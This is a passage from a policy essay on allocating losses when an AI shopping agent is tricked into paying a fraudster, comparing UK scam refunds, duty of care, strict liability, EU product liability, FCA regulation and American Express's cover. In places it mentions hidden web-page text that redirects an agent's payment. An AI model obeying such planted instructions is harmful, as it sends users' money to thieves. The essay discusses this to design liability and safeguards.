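The firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and compliance. Subtracting this from £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This benefit is less certain because the rule may have moved some fraud to payments it doesn't cover. Reported losses from scams that send money abroad, which are outside the rule, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole rise, and if scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown. Scams through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose sharply, but that growth began before the rule.

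### Did refunds make people careless?

Banks warned that customers might stop checking whom they were paying, or might invent scams to claim refunds. In the evaluation, firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had committed the fraud, although a few firms suspected more fraud by customers than they could prove.

PSR (2026) reports that firms refused about 1,700 claims for lack of caution in the first quarter of 2026, down from a quarterly average of about 2,200 over the previous four quarters. Refusals fell from 3% to 2% of all claims, a total that includes claims that were never eligible for a refund. The 1,700 refusals were roughly 3% of the 58,400 eligible claims. Over the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible scams.

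A low refusal rate could mean that people stayed careful or that banks can rarely prove carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that the caution rule was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the refund rule existed, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a rule they have never heard of.

### What the British evidence can show about AI agents

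The evidence supports Calabresi's idea that companies look for ways to prevent losses they have to pay for. Some precautions British banks adopted should work just as well when software sends the money. A bank that closes a thief's account protects payers whether the thief fools them or their agents.

Other precautions depend on a person. Banks improved their on-screen warnings and hired specialist staff to talk victims out of a payment, a practice they call "breaking the spell". An agent may dismiss an on-screen warning. A call to Ana might work better than a call to most victims, because nobody has spent weeks winning her trust, but she would know very little about the shop.

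The evaluation's evidence is weakest for small purchases like Ana's. The number of scam payments fell at first but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in lower-value scams, particularly those involving goods and services. Fraudsters who can deceive thousands of agents with one page may well prefer small payments, because banks are less likely to stop those.

The figures on carelessness are a poor guide to payments made by agents. Someone who makes a payment herself has to decide whether to trust the recipient, whereas Ana decides once how much freedom to give her agent. A provider could also make that decision for her, for example by advertising that her bank will refund any scam. The British data contains no such cases because almost nobody was using agents to pay when firms collected it.

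A refund rule that charges only banks also gives providers no direct reason to improve their agents. The Payments Association (2026) makes a similar complaint about social media, arguing that refund rules operate at the last stage of a fraud, while many scams begin with an advertisement or a marketplace listing. The association represents payment companies that want somebody else to pay, but its argument is consistent with the cheapest-preventer test and applies more strongly to a provider whose software chose the fake shop.

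### Extending the refund rule

The quickest reform would be for the PSR to change its definition of a scam so that refunds cover payments by deceived agents. Freshfields suggests that regulators might use the existing refund rule as a model for fraud involving agents. Ana would normally get her money within days and wouldn't have to prove what her agent had relied on. Her bank and the thief's bank would split the refund equally, each bearing £300 if she got back the full £600, or £250 if her bank deducted the maximum £100 excess.

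The provider would pay nothing under this reform, so regulators might also let banks recover money from a careless provider. Under the EU's provisional deal on payment services, an online platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would similarly have to compensate banks that have refunded the victims. An AI agent's provider could owe compensation when the agent pays an unfamiliar shop without a basic scam check.

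### Duties and strict liability for providers

Providers already owe their customers some duties. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms cannot remove that duty. If Ana's provider shipped an agent with no protection against known scams, she might have a claim. But she would have to prove that the provider fell below a standard that no court has yet defined for AI agents. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such failures easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

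Legislators could set out what reasonable care requires, such as testing agents against common scams, separating the user's instructions from text on web pages, and keeping the records needed to investigate a loss. A provider that met this standard would not be liable, so Ana would still bear the loss if a scam deceived her agent despite these precautions.

Strict liability would make the provider pay without proof of carelessness. It suits a technology that outsiders find hard to inspect, because the provider knows most about which deceptions its agent can resist and would have to weigh the cost of each precaution against the losses it would prevent. Ana would also avoid an argument about technical standards. Strict liability probably fits best in the hidden-instruction case, since neither Ana nor her bank can see the text and only the provider can change how the agent handles it.

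The drawback is that the provider would also pay for losses it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost. It would pass the expense on to all its users, including cautious ones, or might require users to approve every purchase. One newly discovered weakness could also affect thousands of users in a day and bankrupt a small provider, leaving Ana with nobody to sue. A strict rule would therefore need compulsory insurance, much as drivers must insure against injuring other people.

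### Why product liability leaves out Ana's £600

The EU has just extended strict liability to software, but the new rules don't cover losses like Ana's. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the destruction of data that the victim did not use for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself.

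Oddly, this means a user could claim the cost of recovering her family photographs if hidden text made an agent delete them, but would have no claim under the directive if it made the agent send away her savings. Britain's older equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers death, injury and property damage, and lawyers generally don't read it as covering purely financial loss either.

The usual reason for excluding financial loss, that it can spread without limit, is weak here because Ana's loss is a known amount that left one account. A faulty machine that stops one factory, by contrast, may cost the factory's customers money, and their customers too. Legislators could allow claims for money that a defective AI agent sends to a fraudster without allowing every kind of financial claim. Ana would still have to show that the agent was defective, which isn't obvious if it resists most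 scams and was deceived by one.

### Bringing providers under financial regulation

British financial regulation applies to specified activities, so a general-purpose AI tool can influence a person's financial decisions without its provider needing FCA authorisation. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, examined this boundary in a review completed in July 2026. His survey of 5,026 UK adults found that 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice, but only around two in five people could identify what protection they would have.

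Mills recommends that, within three to six months, the FCA investigate AI tools outside its remit. The regulator could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation or leave things as they are. He also wants a framework for identifying agents, recording what users have authorised and allocating liability. He would prefer to develop standards through open finance, a system for sharing customers' financial data with their permission. He thinks existing regulation remains sound, and he makes no proposal about who should pay when an agent is deceived.

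The FCA has since gone somewhat further. Albu reports that the regulator warned providers in its November 2026 guidance that some agents may need authorisation at launch and that others could become subject to regulation as they develop.

Authorisation would make it easier for Ana to claim a refund, but would not refund her automatically. She could normally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides what is fair without a full trial. Regulators can also require insurance, as they already do for companies that initiate payments from customers' bank accounts. The cost would fall hardest on small providers, and a badly drafted rule could require authorisation for a chatbot that only compares savings accounts.

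### American Express's voluntary cover

A payment company may also accept the loss voluntarily to persuade people to use agents. In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers from "charges related to AI agent error". *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) sets two main conditions. The agent must be registered with the company and must send it an authenticated record of what the customer intended to buy. American Express was still developing the specification for registering agents when it made the promise.

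Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry had not worked out what to do when the agent makes a mistake but the customer and merchant do not. Under its plan, American Express would back both. It is well placed to try this because it issues many of its own cards and runs the network they use, so it doesn't need to negotiate with hundreds of banks over how to split the losses.

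The cover also gives providers a reason to register and keep good records, which would help resolve disputes. But Payments Dive notes that terms and conditions will apply, and these matter a lot in Ana's case. An agent that pays a fake shop has arguably followed its instructions correctly based on false information, so the company might not count the payment as an error. People with cheap, unregistered agents would have no cover, and they may be the most likely to need it.

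### Splitting the £600

The table applies each proposal to Ana's purchase, on the assumption that nobody recovers money from the fraudster. In the steering case, the amount at stake is the £140 price difference between the two fridges.

| Proposal | False-fact case | Hidden-instruction case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam refunds extended to deceived agents | Ana £0 to £100; the two banks share the rest equally | The same if the payment was authorised; otherwise Ana's bank £600 | Ana £140 |
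| Scam refunds, with recovery from careless providers | Ana £0 to £100; the provider up to the whole of the rest | The same if the payment was authorised; otherwise the provider up to £600 | Ana £140 |
| Duty of care for providers | Provider £600 if it was careless; otherwise Ana £600 | Provider £600 if it was careless; otherwise Ana £600 | Provider £140 if it was careless; otherwise Ana £140 |
| Strict liability for deceived agents | Provider £600 | Provider £600 | Ana £140, unless the rule covers poor choices |
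| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Ana £600 | Ana £600 | Ana £140 |
| Financial regulation of providers | Provider up to £600 if the ombudsman upholds a complaint | Provider up to £600 if the ombudsman upholds a complaint | Provider up to £140 if the ombudsman upholds a complaint |
| American Express's cover | American Express £600 if this counts as agent error | Probably American Express £600, since the charge doesn't match her recorded intent | Probably Ana £140 |

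Refunding the customer and then recovering money from careless providers seems to fit the cheapest-preventer test best. Ana gets her money quickly from a company she can find, the thief's bank still has a reason to close his account, and the provider has a reason to run the check. It is harder to decide how much the provider should pay. If a careless provider always had to cover the whole refund, the thief's bank would lose its incentive to close the account in those cases. A fixed three-way split of £200 each would be simpler, but a provider that had tested its agent thoroughly would pay as much as one that had done nothing. Regulators could start with equal shares and excuse any company that meets a published standard, leaving the others to cover its share.

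Ana would bear the £140 loss in the steering case under most of these proposals, and the test supports that result fairly well. Her provider may be best placed to prevent the loss, but finding out whether an agent chose the wrong fridge could easily cost more than £140. A regulator that tests agents on thousands of purchases could find the same weakness much more cheaply.
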